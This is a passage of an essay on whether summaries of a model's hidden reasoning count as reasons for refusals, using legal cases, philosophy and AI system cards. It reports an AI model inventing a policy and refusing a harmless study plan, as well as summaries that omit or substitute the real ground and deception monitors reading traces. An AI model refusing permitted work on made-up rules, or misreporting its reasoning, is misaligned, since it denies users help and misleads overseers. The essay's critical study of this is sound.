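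A developer could use this distinction to its advantage. Because it has full authority over its own model, it resembles the appeal court when it reviews a refusal, and could declare the refusal correct for a reason the model never gave. But the refused user has no authority to decide what outcome the developer's rules should lead to, and she can only contest a reason that someone has given her. The stricter rule therefore makes sense for a dispute between her and the developer, even if the developer uses a looser one when it checks its models internally.

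The rule on agencies is also less strict in practice. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, an article for American administrative lawyers, describes how courts look for ways around it. An institution that says it will stand by its stated reasons may likewise find exceptions when those reasons prove inconvenient.

### Five conditions

No single case sets out everything that a statement of reasons needs. Taken together with Schauer's account, the cases suggest five conditions:

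- The decision-maker adopts the statement as its own.
- The statement gives the ground on which the decision-maker acted.
- The decision-maker gives it at the time of the decision, or within tight limits afterwards.
- It is specific enough for the person to challenge.
- It binds the decision-maker in like cases.

None of these requires anyone to publish the deliberation, so a hidden trace does not by itself stop a summary from meeting them. The leaflet writer's summary, which mentions "safety guidelines", meets only one of them.

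### The leaflet refusal under the conditions

The summary meets the condition of timing better than most official letters do. According to Anthropic, summaries of Claude's reasoning can reach the user while the reasoning is still going on, so she may read the grounds before she learns the outcome. This early start may also explain why such summaries read like a running commentary. A summarizer that starts before the model has reached a decision can only report that the model is checking something.

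If the leaflet writer asks afterwards why the model declined, the model writes a new text, and the English rules on late reasons are a sensible guide to its value. The new text could clarify the phrase about guidelines, but it could not safely replace one ground with another, because the developer might then be defending the refusal with whatever reason held up best. The same rules would not stop a developer from admitting a mistake. The leaflet writer would be unlikely to object if the model replied that it had overlooked her purpose, even though that would contradict the summary.

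The summary does not give the actual ground of the decision, because it cites the guidelines and not the supposedly missing purpose. Even so, she might do well to hold the developer to this wrong ground. The Commission in *Chenery* lost because it claimed to apply a rule that did not exist, and the leaflet refusal has the same defect. The published rule allows ordinary safety information, so she could compare it with the summary and show, without the trace, that the stated ground does not support the refusal.

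The developer could then reconsider, as the Commission did, and refuse again on a better ground. Black's complaint about making people use more words would apply if the refusal were sound, but here the real ground is false, and the developer would have to state it to a person who had already disproved it in their opening sentence.

All this depends on her working out the ground from two words in the summary, and they are too vague for her to do that with confidence. English law requires more where the stakes are high. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases*, a set of notes for law students, describes a ruling on the minimum terms that the Home Secretary set for prisoners before they could seek parole. The House of Lords held that he had to disclose his reasoning, including why he departed from the judges' recommendations, partly so that a prisoner could challenge the decision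 effectively. A leaflet matters far less than a prison term, but specific reasons would serve the same purpose.

A specific reason would take very little text. Black worried that courts would bog agencies down in a "quagmire of minutiae", and a developer might fear the same from millions of refusals. But "I'm declining because you haven't said why you need this" is only ten words long. It is shorter than the summary she received, and more useful because she could answer it at once.

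The condition about like cases is harder for any automatic summary to meet. If the reason for refusing the leaflet writer was that questions about mixing household chemicals are too dangerous to answer, the developer is committed to refusing a manufacturer who wants to write a warning label. If the reason was that she stated no purpose, the developer is committed to answering the next teacher who states one. Having either commitment in writing would be useful, because someone would soon notice that the first is absurd.

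The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts institutions, which often treat an earlier decision as a reason to decide the same way again, with individuals, who tend to decide each question on its merits and may not mind being inconsistent with their last decision. A model answering a request resembles the individual. It does not normally see the refusals it gave other people, so it cannot detect when it is departing from them. Only the developer can make the treatment of requests consistent, by changing the rules, the training or the instructions.

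Even people who know that their reasons will bind them find it hard to write for later cases. *Judges as Rulemakers* (Sherwin, 2006) discusses Schauer's concern that judges will see the facts of the case before them as more typical than they are. A judge who wants to be fair to the people in the courtroom may then give reasons that work badly in later cases. A summarizer has even less reason to account for later cases, because its task is to condense the reasoning about one request. A developer that treated its summaries as binding would end up with many rules that nobody meant to write.

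### The clerk's draft

The condition that the decision-maker adopt the statement raises the most serious doubt about the comparison with courts. In many American courts, law clerks write the first drafts of opinions. The judge reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the opinion is then accepted as a statement of the judge's reasons even though the judge did not choose every word. In this comparison, the summarizer is the clerk and the reasoning model is the judge.

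But the reasoning model, at least in Anthropic's system, never receives the summary. A clerk who issued opinions in a judge's name without ever showing them to the judge would soon be fired.

Cases about official decisions show why reading matters. The challengers in *Overton Park* alleged that the Secretary had merely relied on the city council instead of making up his own mind, and the government produced sworn statements that he had decided for himself. In *Morgan*, the Secretary's testimony, though improper, showed that he had worked through the record and conferred with the examiner who heard the evidence. Courts presume that officials do this kind of work unless there is reason to think otherwise, but that presumption cannot apply to a model that never receives the text.

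A developer could close the gap by sending each summary back to the reasoning model for approval. The user would wait longer, because the summary could no longer arrive while the model was still reasoning. The approval also might not help much, since the leaflet writer's model, having failed to detect its mistake, would find nothing false in the summary and would probably approve it.

A model's approval of a summary may also be worth less than a judge's signature on an opinion. A judge who signs an opinion can be reversed on appeal, and lawyers will quote it back to the same judge in later cases. A model that approved a summary would face nothing comparable, and would normally begin the next conversation with no record of having approved it.

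The difficulty would have been smaller if the reasoning model had given its reason in the answer, which it writes itself. That counts in favour of stating the reason for a refusal in the answer and using the summary, if at all, as background.

### The developer as decision-maker

A defender of summaries can reply that the comparison treats the wrong party as the judge, because it is the developer that refuses the request. The developer wrote the rules, trained the model, chose the summarizer and can change any of them. It is also the only party that can be sued, embarrassed or persuaded. On this view, the two models act as its staff. Large organisations often have one employee decide a case and another write the letter, and the first may never see the letter. It still counts as a statement of the organisation's reasons because the organisation stands by it.

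*Ermakov* supports this reply. The council produced evidence that its real reasons differed from those in its decision letter, but the court held it to the reasons in the letter. Likewise, a developer that adopted its summaries could not escape an embarrassing one by pointing out that the summary was never an input to the reasoning model.

It is a separate question whether any developer has adopted its summaries as statements of reasons. Anthropic's claim that its summaries keep the key ideas is an assurance about accuracy, and a company can believe that its summaries are usually accurate without agreeing to be bound by any of them.

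The developer would have to adopt its model's summaries in general and in advance, since they reach users within seconds and no employee can read each one first. Businesses already do something similar when they let staff write to customers on headed paper without a director seeing each letter. The developer would announce that, when its model refuses a request, the reason given in the summary is the developer's own. It would then have several new obligations to the user.

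The company would have to defend the refusal on that ground or decide again, which is sometimes legitimate. In the case that the UK Human Rights Blog describes, a parish council challenged the permission for a development. By the time of the appeal, the planning authority had made the decision again and corrected its reasons. It conceded that the development did not comply with its policy but found it justified anyway. The parish council lost, partly because of this new decision, but the concession was then on record for the next applicant to use. An AI developer that reran the leaflet request and still refused would have to give an equally good reason.

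It would also need a person or process to receive the challenge. A user who typed her objection into the chat would be writing to the same model that overlooked her sentence, and might get a better answer or the same one. Either way, the company would not learn that its stated reason was wrong.

Consistency would be the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a developer refuses to answer a student's cybersecurity question but would answer it for a verified professional. If the developer's adopted reason mentioned only the danger of the question, it would apply equally to both, and the student could fairly ask why the professional would get an answer. The developer would have to add that the refusal depended on the student's account. It would also have to keep track of the reasons it had adopted to know when its later decisions were contradicting them.

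Some refusals would fall outside the scheme because the developer did not really decide them. If the school that runs the website has told the model to discuss only term dates, the model refuses other questions because of the school's instruction. The developer could report that a deployer's instruction caused the refusal, but only the school could stand by that instruction as a reason.

These obligations might lead a cautious company to make its summaries vaguer. Staff could approve one sentence and attach it to every refusal in a category, much like the explanations that come with Anthropic's classifier refusals. Such a sentence is easy to adopt because everyone knows in advance what it commits the company to, but it is too general for most users to challenge. A summary would therefore have to meet the condition on specificity as well as the condition on adoption. Otherwise, companies would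 safely adopt reasons that are useless to users.

The developer would also be vouching that the summary gave the model's actual reason for refusing, not a pretext. The council in *Ermakov* had to rely on its officer to explain his decision. A developer can compare the summary with the trace, so to the extent that traces are accurate, it would have less excuse than the council for standing by the wrong reason.

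## The case that a summary of a hidden trace is not a statement of reasons

Only the developer can compare a summary with its trace, so a user whose request is refused has to take the summary on trust. Some critics think this alone disqualifies it as a statement of reasons. They also have other objections, which are easy to confuse because one bad summary can raise all of them.

### Three complaints

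One complaint is that the user cannot verify the summary. The leaflet writer's summary happened to be accurate, but it would have looked the same to her if it had been wrong.

Another is that the decider did not write it. In Anthropic's system, one model declines the request and a different one describes the reasoning.

The remaining complaint is that the summary gives the user too little to contest. The leaflet writer cannot tell from the phrase "safety guidelines" which guideline the model applied or what it believed about her request.

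A developer could fix any one of these problems without fixing the others. If outside auditors compared a large sample of summaries with their traces and published the error rate, users would know how far to trust a summary, but a vague one would still be vague. If the answering model gave its own reason in the answer, the reason would come from the model that made the decision, but the user still couldn't check it. A summarizer could also name the deciding fact, such as the user not having stated a purpose. The leaflet writer could then respond immediately by stating hers, even though she couldn't verify the summary and the model that declined her request hadn't written it.

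Her most urgent problem is probably that she has nothing to contest. But specific reasons carry a risk, because if a summary named the wrong fact, she would waste effort disproving something that had played no part in the refusal.

### What the published critics wanted

Willison (2024) objected to hidden traces in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day OpenAI released o1-preview. He builds software on language models and was frustrated that OpenAI billed him for reasoning he couldn't see. He wrote that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me", and that running a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model handled it felt like a big step backwards.

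This complaint is about debugging. A programmer who wants the next version of a prompt to work can try twenty versions and count the successes without a trace. A refused user instead wants someone to correct a decision about one request. The two interests overlap when a user complains to a deployer. If the leaflet writer reported her refusal to the school, the school's programmer would need the line about the missing purpose to understand what had gone wrong.

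Willison also quoted a summary that readers could check against a crossword grid. While solving the puzzle, o1-preview displayed a note that the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down did not match, and that it was considering "CONS" instead of "LIES". Summaries of hidden traces can therefore be specific, but a refusal, unlike a crossword, does not provide a way to test whether the reasoning is right.

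*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a newsletter essay published by Asimov's Addendum in 2025, when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model, makes the complaint about verification most directly. It pointed out that no tools existed to assess how faithful the summaries were to the full trace, and that outsiders had few ways to tell how faithful the trace was to the model's actual reasoning. A reader of a summary therefore depends on two links, from the summary to the trace and from the trace to whatever produced the answer, and can inspect neither.

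The essay mainly concerned audit and research. It described lawyers, doctors and people facing major life decisions who rely on a model's conclusions and may need to examine how it reached them. Asimov's Addendum proposed graded access: full traces for businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable decision processes for regulators of high-risk systems. A private user whose request a model has declined belongs to none of these groups. The essay also praised Anthropic for showing the full trace, but no display setting for Claude now shows it.

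In online discussions of o1, other critics worried about oversight. They argued that if users never saw the traces, people would read almost none of them, because no company could employ enough staff to do it. Automated monitors partly address this worry, but a monitor designed to detect manipulation would not necessarily flag a model that overlooked a sentence about a school leaflet.

These critics explained why programmers, auditors and researchers need more than a summary, but they did not argue that a developer owes anything to a person its model has refused. That argument has to come from political and legal philosophy.

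### Power that people can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, includes the prompts that ChatGPT refuses among his examples of decisions that someone might explain. He is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and his argument starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. To govern, in his sense, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. The argument runs roughly as follows:

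1. Anyone who governs others when the stakes are high must do so legitimately, which means within limits and by fair procedures, and must have the authority to do it.
2. These conditions hold only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they hold.
3. People can find this out only if those in power can explain their decisions.
4. Technology companies use AI systems to govern people.

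Therefore, the companies must be able to explain the decisions they make with those systems.

Lazar defends the second premise with a story about a town that appoints a hundred special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. One constable orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish she didn't drop. If he had authority, the order would give her some reason to comply. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority, because he cannot show that he has it.

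A refusal that cites "safety guidelines" has a similar weakness. The guidelines may exist and may well forbid the request, but the user has no evidence that they caused the refusal. In a passage on GPT-4 that he was still revising in mid-2023, Lazar complained that the model decided whether to respond to a prompt on "entirely opaque grounds". The cause could be a content filter, the original training or the later fine-tuning, and it was unclear how the results corresponded to OpenAI's vague terms of service. He thought OpenAI could in principle explain any given decision much more clearly. He welcomed Anthropic's publication of a constitution for Claude but noted that how Claude applied it remained opaque.

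Lazar asks for the rules a system applied, the evidence it used, the people responsible and whether it treated like cases alike. He considers technical accounts of how a model works inessential, and does not ask for the trace. He also asks whether a decision was robust, meaning that a minor change in the input would not have reversed it. Someone could test the leaflet refusal for robustness without reading any of the model's reasoning, by resubmitting the request with the stated purpose moved from the first sentence to the second, or put in capital letters. If the model then answered, the refusal was not robust.

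Lazar also thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. The powerful need only be able to explain their decisions when asked, and where each decision matters little but the total effect is large, explaining the system as a whole may be enough. Most refusals are decisions of this kind. To the objection that explanations help people cheat, Lazar replies that representatives can receive them on the public's behalf, in a secure setting if necessary, as happens with military secrets. A developer that feared teaching users which phrases unlock dangerous help could do the same, but the leaflet writer would then receive no explanation herself.

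The fourth premise is the easiest to resist. A user who dislikes one model's refusals can often try another model, which she could not do with a government. Lazar doubts that people truly consent to the terms of digital services, because opting out of the digital world is too hard. But switching chatbots is much easier than that. His argument would be stronger if the leading developers all refused the same requests, or if a public service offered only one model.

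### The ability to argue one's own case

The individual user has a better advocate in Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities that lets people put their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities, because nobody tells him the charge or the procedure. Vredenburgh compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a complex, proprietary model and could find nobody to explain why. Her argument can be set out in this way:

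1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they are subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The explanations must be true, because false ones are useless or harmful, and people must be able to understand them. Vredenburgh asks for an outline of the relevant rules, the reasons for them and for applying them to the case, and general information about how people can meet them. She does not usually ask for the decision-maker's motivating reasons, the considerations the decision-maker actually acted on.

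She supports this restriction with the example of an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had earned little or none. Once the method was public, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning how the system had handled their files.

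In that case the rule was defective, so publishing it exposed the error. For the leaflet writer, a sound rule was misapplied, so seeing the rule alone is not enough. Vredenburgh's requirement can still help her, because an explanation of why the rule applied to her request would have to mention the supposedly missing purpose. One true sentence would be enough, and a summarizer could write it.

The trace might even serve her less well. Vredenburgh describes a job applicant who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with the same evidence, so Vredenburgh concludes that they also need explanations and free expert help. A raw trace is evidence of this kind. The leaflet writer's short trace would be easy to use, but a trace of many pages,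 full of abandoned ideas, might mean as little to most users as the word "red".

An explanation can also have too little detail to be useful. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices denying them benefits for "failure to cooperate." They used to be able to call a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing, but now they had no one to call. The one-sentence explanations that come with some of Anthropic's classifier refusals leave users in much the same position.

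Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid and that seriously affect their lives. A school leaflet probably falls outside the right. It would be different if a welfare office used a reasoning model to handle applications and the model declined to process one. Even then, she warns, an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process.

Her third and fourth premises assume that someone can obtain a true explanation from the system. Taylor (2023) doubts this in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the explanations people want from automated decisions are difficult, if not impossible, to extract. She proposes judging such systems by their outcomes instead. For refusals, this could mean measuring how often a model declines harmless requests and requiring the developer to reduce that rate. This would help future users, but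 the leaflet writer would still have no answer to her request and no reason for the refusal.

### Sincerity without a speaker

The complaint about authorship draws its best support from a theory about judges. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that judges must believe the reasons they give in their opinions. A speaker is sincere, on his definition, if she intends to say something and believes it. His argument has these steps:

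1. Court decisions have the coercive force of society behind them, so judges must be able to justify them in terms that those affected can in principle understand and accept.
2. People can judge whether a justification is sound only if the court makes its grounds public.
3. Unless judges are sincere, their actual grounds escape public scrutiny.

Therefore, judges have a general duty to give sincere reasons, with narrow exceptions for extraordinary cases.

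Schwartzman separates sincerity from candour, which involves disclosing more. He imagines a judge who believes that either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the one that would extend the law, but his two colleagues reject it, so he writes an opinion based only on the reason they share. He is sincere because he believes what he wrote, but he is not fully candid because he left out the reason he found more compelling. According to the article's abstract, Schwartzman holds that sincere justifications satisfy the demands of legitimate adjudication, however desirable candour may be.

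On this view, a statement of reasons can omit much of a trace, but someone has to believe the statement. It is hard to say who believes a summary of a refusal. The model that refused never saw the summary, and the summarizer had no reasons of its own for refusing. Whether language models have beliefs at all is also disputed. The developer may believe that its summaries are generally accurate, but that is not a belief about this particular summary.

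In Schwartzman's analysis, a statement is neither sincere nor insincere if the speaker did not intend to say it, as when someone in a heated argument mixes up two judges' names and criticises the wrong one. A summary that nobody at the company has read seems to belong in the same category. Calling it a lie would be unfair to the developer, but that does not make it anyone's sincere account of why the request failed.

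A statement can also mislead without containing anything false. Schwartzman repeats the story of Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed on. The summary shown to the leaflet writer misled her in a similar way, though without any intention to deceive. *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists not misleading among judges' obligations, along with sincere belief and a conscientious effort to make their reasoning intelligible, but treats fuller candour as an ideal.

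A developer can fairly object that it is not a court. Refusing to answer a question does not send anyone to prison, so the first premise applies only weakly. But a developer who makes this objection gives up the comparison with courts that defenders of summaries rely on.

### When the record contradicts the reason

Schwartzman and Vredenburgh ask for true accounts, and neither requires publishing everything behind a decision. But the recipient can't always tell from reading an account whether it is true. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

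The Secretary of Commerce had decided to put a citizenship question back on the national census. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects citizens against racial discrimination in voting. The reason was specific, and he gave it as his own at the time of the decision. It met most of the conditions that a defender of summaries would set.

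Several states and other parties challenged the decision. Soon after the case began, the Secretary filed another memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The challengers then asked for the rest of the record. The government accepted that the existing record was incomplete, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

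Those pages showed that the Secretary began work on the question roughly a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why he wanted it, but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale". The director tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney General. Their formal request drew heavily on the Commerce Department's contributions, and they later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data they supposedly needed.

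The Court found nothing improper in any single step, but it concluded that the evidence as a whole did not fit the department's explanation and that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It sent the matter back to the department without holding that a citizenship question would be unlawful in itself.

A careful reader of the Secretary's stated reason could have suspected a pretext but would have struggled to prove it, and a refused user is in the same position. A summary could be precise, polite and easy to contest, and still name a reason that had little to do with the refusal. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the summarizer misread the trace. The user would then argue against the wrong reason, and the developer might never notice.

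The case gives limited support to publishing traces, though. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that judges should rarely examine a record this extensive, and may not reject a stated reason just because an official also had unstated ones. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reported that Justice Samuel Alito went further in a partial dissent, writing that judges had no authority to ask whether the Secretary's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

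The internal material was also useful because the people who wrote it were writing for each other. If they had expected the public to read every message, they would have written more carefully, and the judges would have learned less. Developers make the same point about traces. It is a good argument against showing every trace to every user, but it doesn't justify preventing everyone outside the company from ever checking one. In the census case, the challengers and the judges saw the record after a first sign that something was wrong. A refused user can't get that far because she receives only the summary.

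### The double standard

Developers can reply that people's reasons are no more reliable. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. A shopper may choose the coat nearest the door and sincerely explain that she liked the cut. People still accept such reasons from each other, and courts accept them from officials. Developers can argue that if a person's explanation counts as a reason even though it may be wrong about the causes, critics should not disqualify a summary for the same fault.

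Lazar considers this objection and rejects its pessimistic view of human reasoning. His stronger reply is that an institution can explain a decision without looking into anyone's mind. Even if an official is wrong about his private motives, the institution can still produce records showing what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented and whether they treated similar cases alike.

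People can also question each other. Suppose a housing officer turns down an applicant because a document is missing. The applicant can ask which document, whether a copy would do, and why a neighbour got a flat without it. The officer may be mistaken about why he first opposed the application, but his answers commit him, as the teacher's remark about lateness committed her. Society can tolerate people often misjudging their own motives because it holds them to the reasons they give.

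A model fits this practice badly because it can hardly be held to its answers. It will answer follow-up questions, but sometimes only by guessing at its earlier reasoning, and nothing it tells the leaflet writer carries over to its next conversation.

Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. A developer can submit the same request a hundred times, include the stated purpose in only half of the copies, and compare the number of refusals in each half. If the numbers are about equal, the purpose probably made little difference, whatever reason appeared in the summary. Nobody can rerun a housing officer's decision this way. The user can try a rough version of the test by rephrasing her question, but a model's responses vary between runs, so a single success may be luck.

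The developer's staff can answer questions and bind the company to the answers, and they can also open the trace and run the test. The research on human self-knowledge is therefore a poor excuse for a company. The shopper misreports her reasons because she has no record of what made her reach for the coat, whereas the developer has an imperfect record and can repeat the decision as often as it likes. But a summary doesn't commit the developer to answering questions or running the test when a user objects. Unless someone at the company takes up her complaint, the leaflet writer can only keep questioning the model that misread her.

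## Whether the summary matches the trace

Anyone who has both texts could determine whether a summary matches its trace. A summary's fidelity is how well it reports the content of the trace. A summary with perfect fidelity may still repeat a mistake the model made in the trace.

### Omission, addition and substitution

A summary has an omission when it leaves out something the refusal depended on. The leaflet writer's summary has one because it does not mention the supposedly missing purpose. Every summary leaves something out, so an auditor needs to tell omissions from ordinary shortening. One test is to delete from the trace the passage that the summary left out, and ask whether the refusal still makes sense. The model would still have declined without its plan to keep the reply short, so the summary can leave that plan out. Without the clause about the purpose, the model would have had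 little reason to decline, since it had just written that safety information would be fine for a protective purpose.

An addition is something in the summary that has no counterpart in the trace. The summarizer might have written:

> The user may be planning to hurt someone, so I'm being careful.

The model never expressed that suspicion. The original summary also contains a small, harmless addition, since it includes a promise to decline "politely" and the trace mentions only brevity.

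A substitution replaces the ground in the trace with another:

> The rules don't allow any discussion of household chemicals, so I'll decline.

This combines an omission with an addition, but it deserves its own name because the user receives a complete, plausible reason that is wrong.

In a single case, a substitution may well do the most damage, because it leads the user to argue against a ban that doesn't exist. But she might discover it by looking up the published rule. If the summary accused her of planning to hurt someone, she would protest, and anyone at the company who opened the trace would see that the summarizer had invented the accusation. If the summary omits a sentence, she doesn't know it's missing, so she has nothing to protest and the developer never hears from her.

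Omission is likely to be the most common error, since summarizing means leaving things out. It is a particular problem for refusals, because a refusal can depend on one clause, and the summary reads just as smoothly without it. By contrast, a reader who knows some mathematics may notice a missing step in a proof.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight models, provides some indirect evidence that omissions outnumber additions. It tested models on questions that came with misleading hints. When a model acknowledged in its trace that the hint had influenced it, the answer left this out 55.4% of the time. For two models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the share was above 90%. In only 0.5% of cases did the answer mention a hint that the trace did not. The models wrote these answers themselves and were not instructed to report on their traces. A summarizer has that instruction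 and may do much better.

### Scoring a summary

Researchers have ways to put numbers on these errors. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) evaluates summaries that allow a model to carry on with a long problem after its earlier reasoning has gone. Fixed rules extract small items from each text, such as numbers, coordinates and moves in a puzzle. The main score for omissions is recall:

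recall = items in the trace that also appear in the summary ÷ all items in the trace

A separate score, the bad-item rate, covers items in the summary that are absent from the source or conflict with it, so it counts additions and substitutions together.

Scoring the leaflet refusal by hand shows that recall is a poor guide. The trace contains about nine items: the question, the toxic gas, the risk that a list could serve as instructions, the rule, the exception for protective purposes, the missing purpose, the decision to decline, the short reply and the plan to name no products. The summary keeps five of them, at least vaguely, for a recall of 56%. A summary that read "I'm declining because the user hasn't stated a protective purpose" would keep only three, for a recall of 33%, but it is the one the leaflet writer needs. A score for refusals would have to give the deciding item far more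 weight than the rest, or just record whether the summary includes it.

### OpenAI's tests of its summarizer

OpenAI tested whether summaries were safe to show. In the system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had trained the summarizer not to produce disallowed content. To check the result, it gave o1-preview the prompts from its standard refusal evaluation. These include requests for hateful content and criminal advice, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't.

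It did not give the number of completions alongside the 0.06% figure, though a rate that low implies at least about 1,500. A bigger limitation is that the test compared the summary with the answer rather than with the trace. OpenAI assumed that the summarizer had introduced any harmful content missing from the answer, but the model could have written that content in its trace and then left it out of the answer. In that case, the summarizer would have failed the test despite reporting the trace accurately. A summarizer that wrote "I'm checking the safety guidelines" about every request would have received a perfect score. The 0.06% figure therefore does not estimate how often a summary gives the wrong reason for a refusal.

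A real refusal in the same system card shows what such a summarizer could hide. To look for deception, OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's traces and answers for about 100,000 synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses, and in about half of those the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. One user asked for a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. The model recalled that institutions warn against using AI to cheat, decided that writing the plan would be "doping", and answered only that it couldn't help. If the applicant had seen a summary that mentioned a check against the guidelines, they would have assumed that a guideline existed.

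The answer gave this applicant no reason. OpenAI's outside testers similarly noticed that some of o1's refusals were terser than GPT-4o's and left out explanatory context. Users depend more on the summary when the answer is shorter.

OpenAI also tested the summarizer for o3 and o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning models. According to their system card, it scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe content on the standard refusal evaluation, which means that about 5% of the summaries broke OpenAI's policies. The answers did better, and o3 scored at least 0.98 in every category, so in roughly 3% or more of o3's responses the summary was unsafe and the answer was not. That is about fifty times the rate in the o1 test, although OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grading in between. The higher rate might even mean that the newer summarizer was more faithful, if it reported more of what the model had written.

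A later system card may contain a newer test of a summarizer, but none is easy to find. In April 2026, OpenAI added a chapter to the o3 card on how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour. Some monitors read only the trace, some read only the actions and final answers, and others read everything. OpenAI reported no monitors that read only the summary, a test that would have measured what a user loses by not seeing the trace.

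### Anthropic's assurance about key ideas

Anthropic states that summarization preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but it gives no figures and describes no test with that statement. It does say that its older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, show the opening of the reasoning in more detail than the rest, which helps people who are refining their prompts. A refused user probably needs more detail near the end instead, because a model usually starts by restating the request and reaches its decision later. In the leaflet trace, the deciding clause is in the second-to-last sentence.

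Whether summaries matched the trace was a smaller problem when Anthropic summarized only long traces. One commenter in the discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quoted the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which Anthropic estimated that about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary. Users could read the rest in full, so a trace as short as the leaflet writer's would have appeared word for word. Other commenters pointed out that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 lacked this statement, and they disagreed about whether the practice had changed. According to the current documentation, any reasoning text that users can read is a summary, however short the trace.

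Someone in that discussion also remembered a social media post about a summarizer that had refused to summarize a sexual role-play. This is hearsay, but if it happened, a user whose request was refused could easily mistake the summarizer's objection for the answering model's reason.

There is little independent evidence on whether the summary matches the trace. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hosted models' reasoning was more detailed than the summaries supplied with it, as one would expect.

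A summary can drop most of the detail and still give the reason for a refusal. The sentence about the unstated protective purpose does this in ten words. The invented summary used 26 and still didn't give the reason, so what the summarizer kept mattered more than how much space it had.

### Summaries that come back empty

Sometimes the deployer asks for a summary and doesn't get one. In July 2025, a programmer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that o3 returned no summary more than 90% of the time, even though he had requested a detailed one. The response he posted showed 512 reasoning tokens and an empty summary field. Others in the thread (*O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*) reported the same problem, and one estimated that summaries arrived about a quarter of the time.

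Someone replying on the forum attributed the fault to "a model-side behavior issue" that was more common in long conversations and when the model used tools before answering. They said the underlying change had since been rolled back, but several programmers answered that the problem persisted. One of them later got summaries from GPT-5 only about half the time. He wanted the summaries so that his product's users could see the steps and trust the result.

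Another programmer in the thread worked around empty summaries by having a second language model write what he called a "fake" reasoning for the interface. That model had no access to the trace, so its text could match the real reasoning only by chance. If the product refused a request, the user could see an invented reason that OpenAI had no part in writing.

A similar fault appeared in March 2026. According to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, requests for concise summaries began returning empty ones on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, while the detailed setting still worked. Another forum member reproduced the problem and forwarded it to OpenAI.

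None of these reports concerned refusals, and forum complaints can't establish how common the fault was. But they show that a deployer who requests summaries can't count on getting one for every refusal. An empty field can also be normal, since newer Claude models leave it empty by default. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a blogger described opening the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool to read Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. A programmer can see that the field is empty and look for the cause, but someone using a finished product usually can't tell whether the summary is missing because of a fault, because of a setting, or because the refusal involved no reasoning.

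### An audit by random sampling

A reviewer inside or outside the company with access to both texts could directly measure how closely the summary matches the trace. The audit would cover refusals from a fixed period, all from the same model and summarizer. The reviewer would exclude requests that a classifier stopped before the model wrote anything, since they have no trace, and would count empty summaries separately.

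The reviewer would draw the refusals at random, because a sample picked by the developer could be flattering. For each one, they would read the trace and mark the passage the refusal depended on before opening the summary. They would then record a match, an omission, an addition or a substitution. A reviewer who read a smooth summary first could come to think that a clause missing from it was unimportant. A second reviewer could repeat part of the work to show how far the results depend on personal judgement.

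Suppose the reviewer finds no mismatches in n pairs. The true mismatch rate, p, may still be above zero. If the pairs are independent, the chance that all of them match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since with any higher rate the reviewer would very probably have found a mismatch. Solving for p takes two steps:

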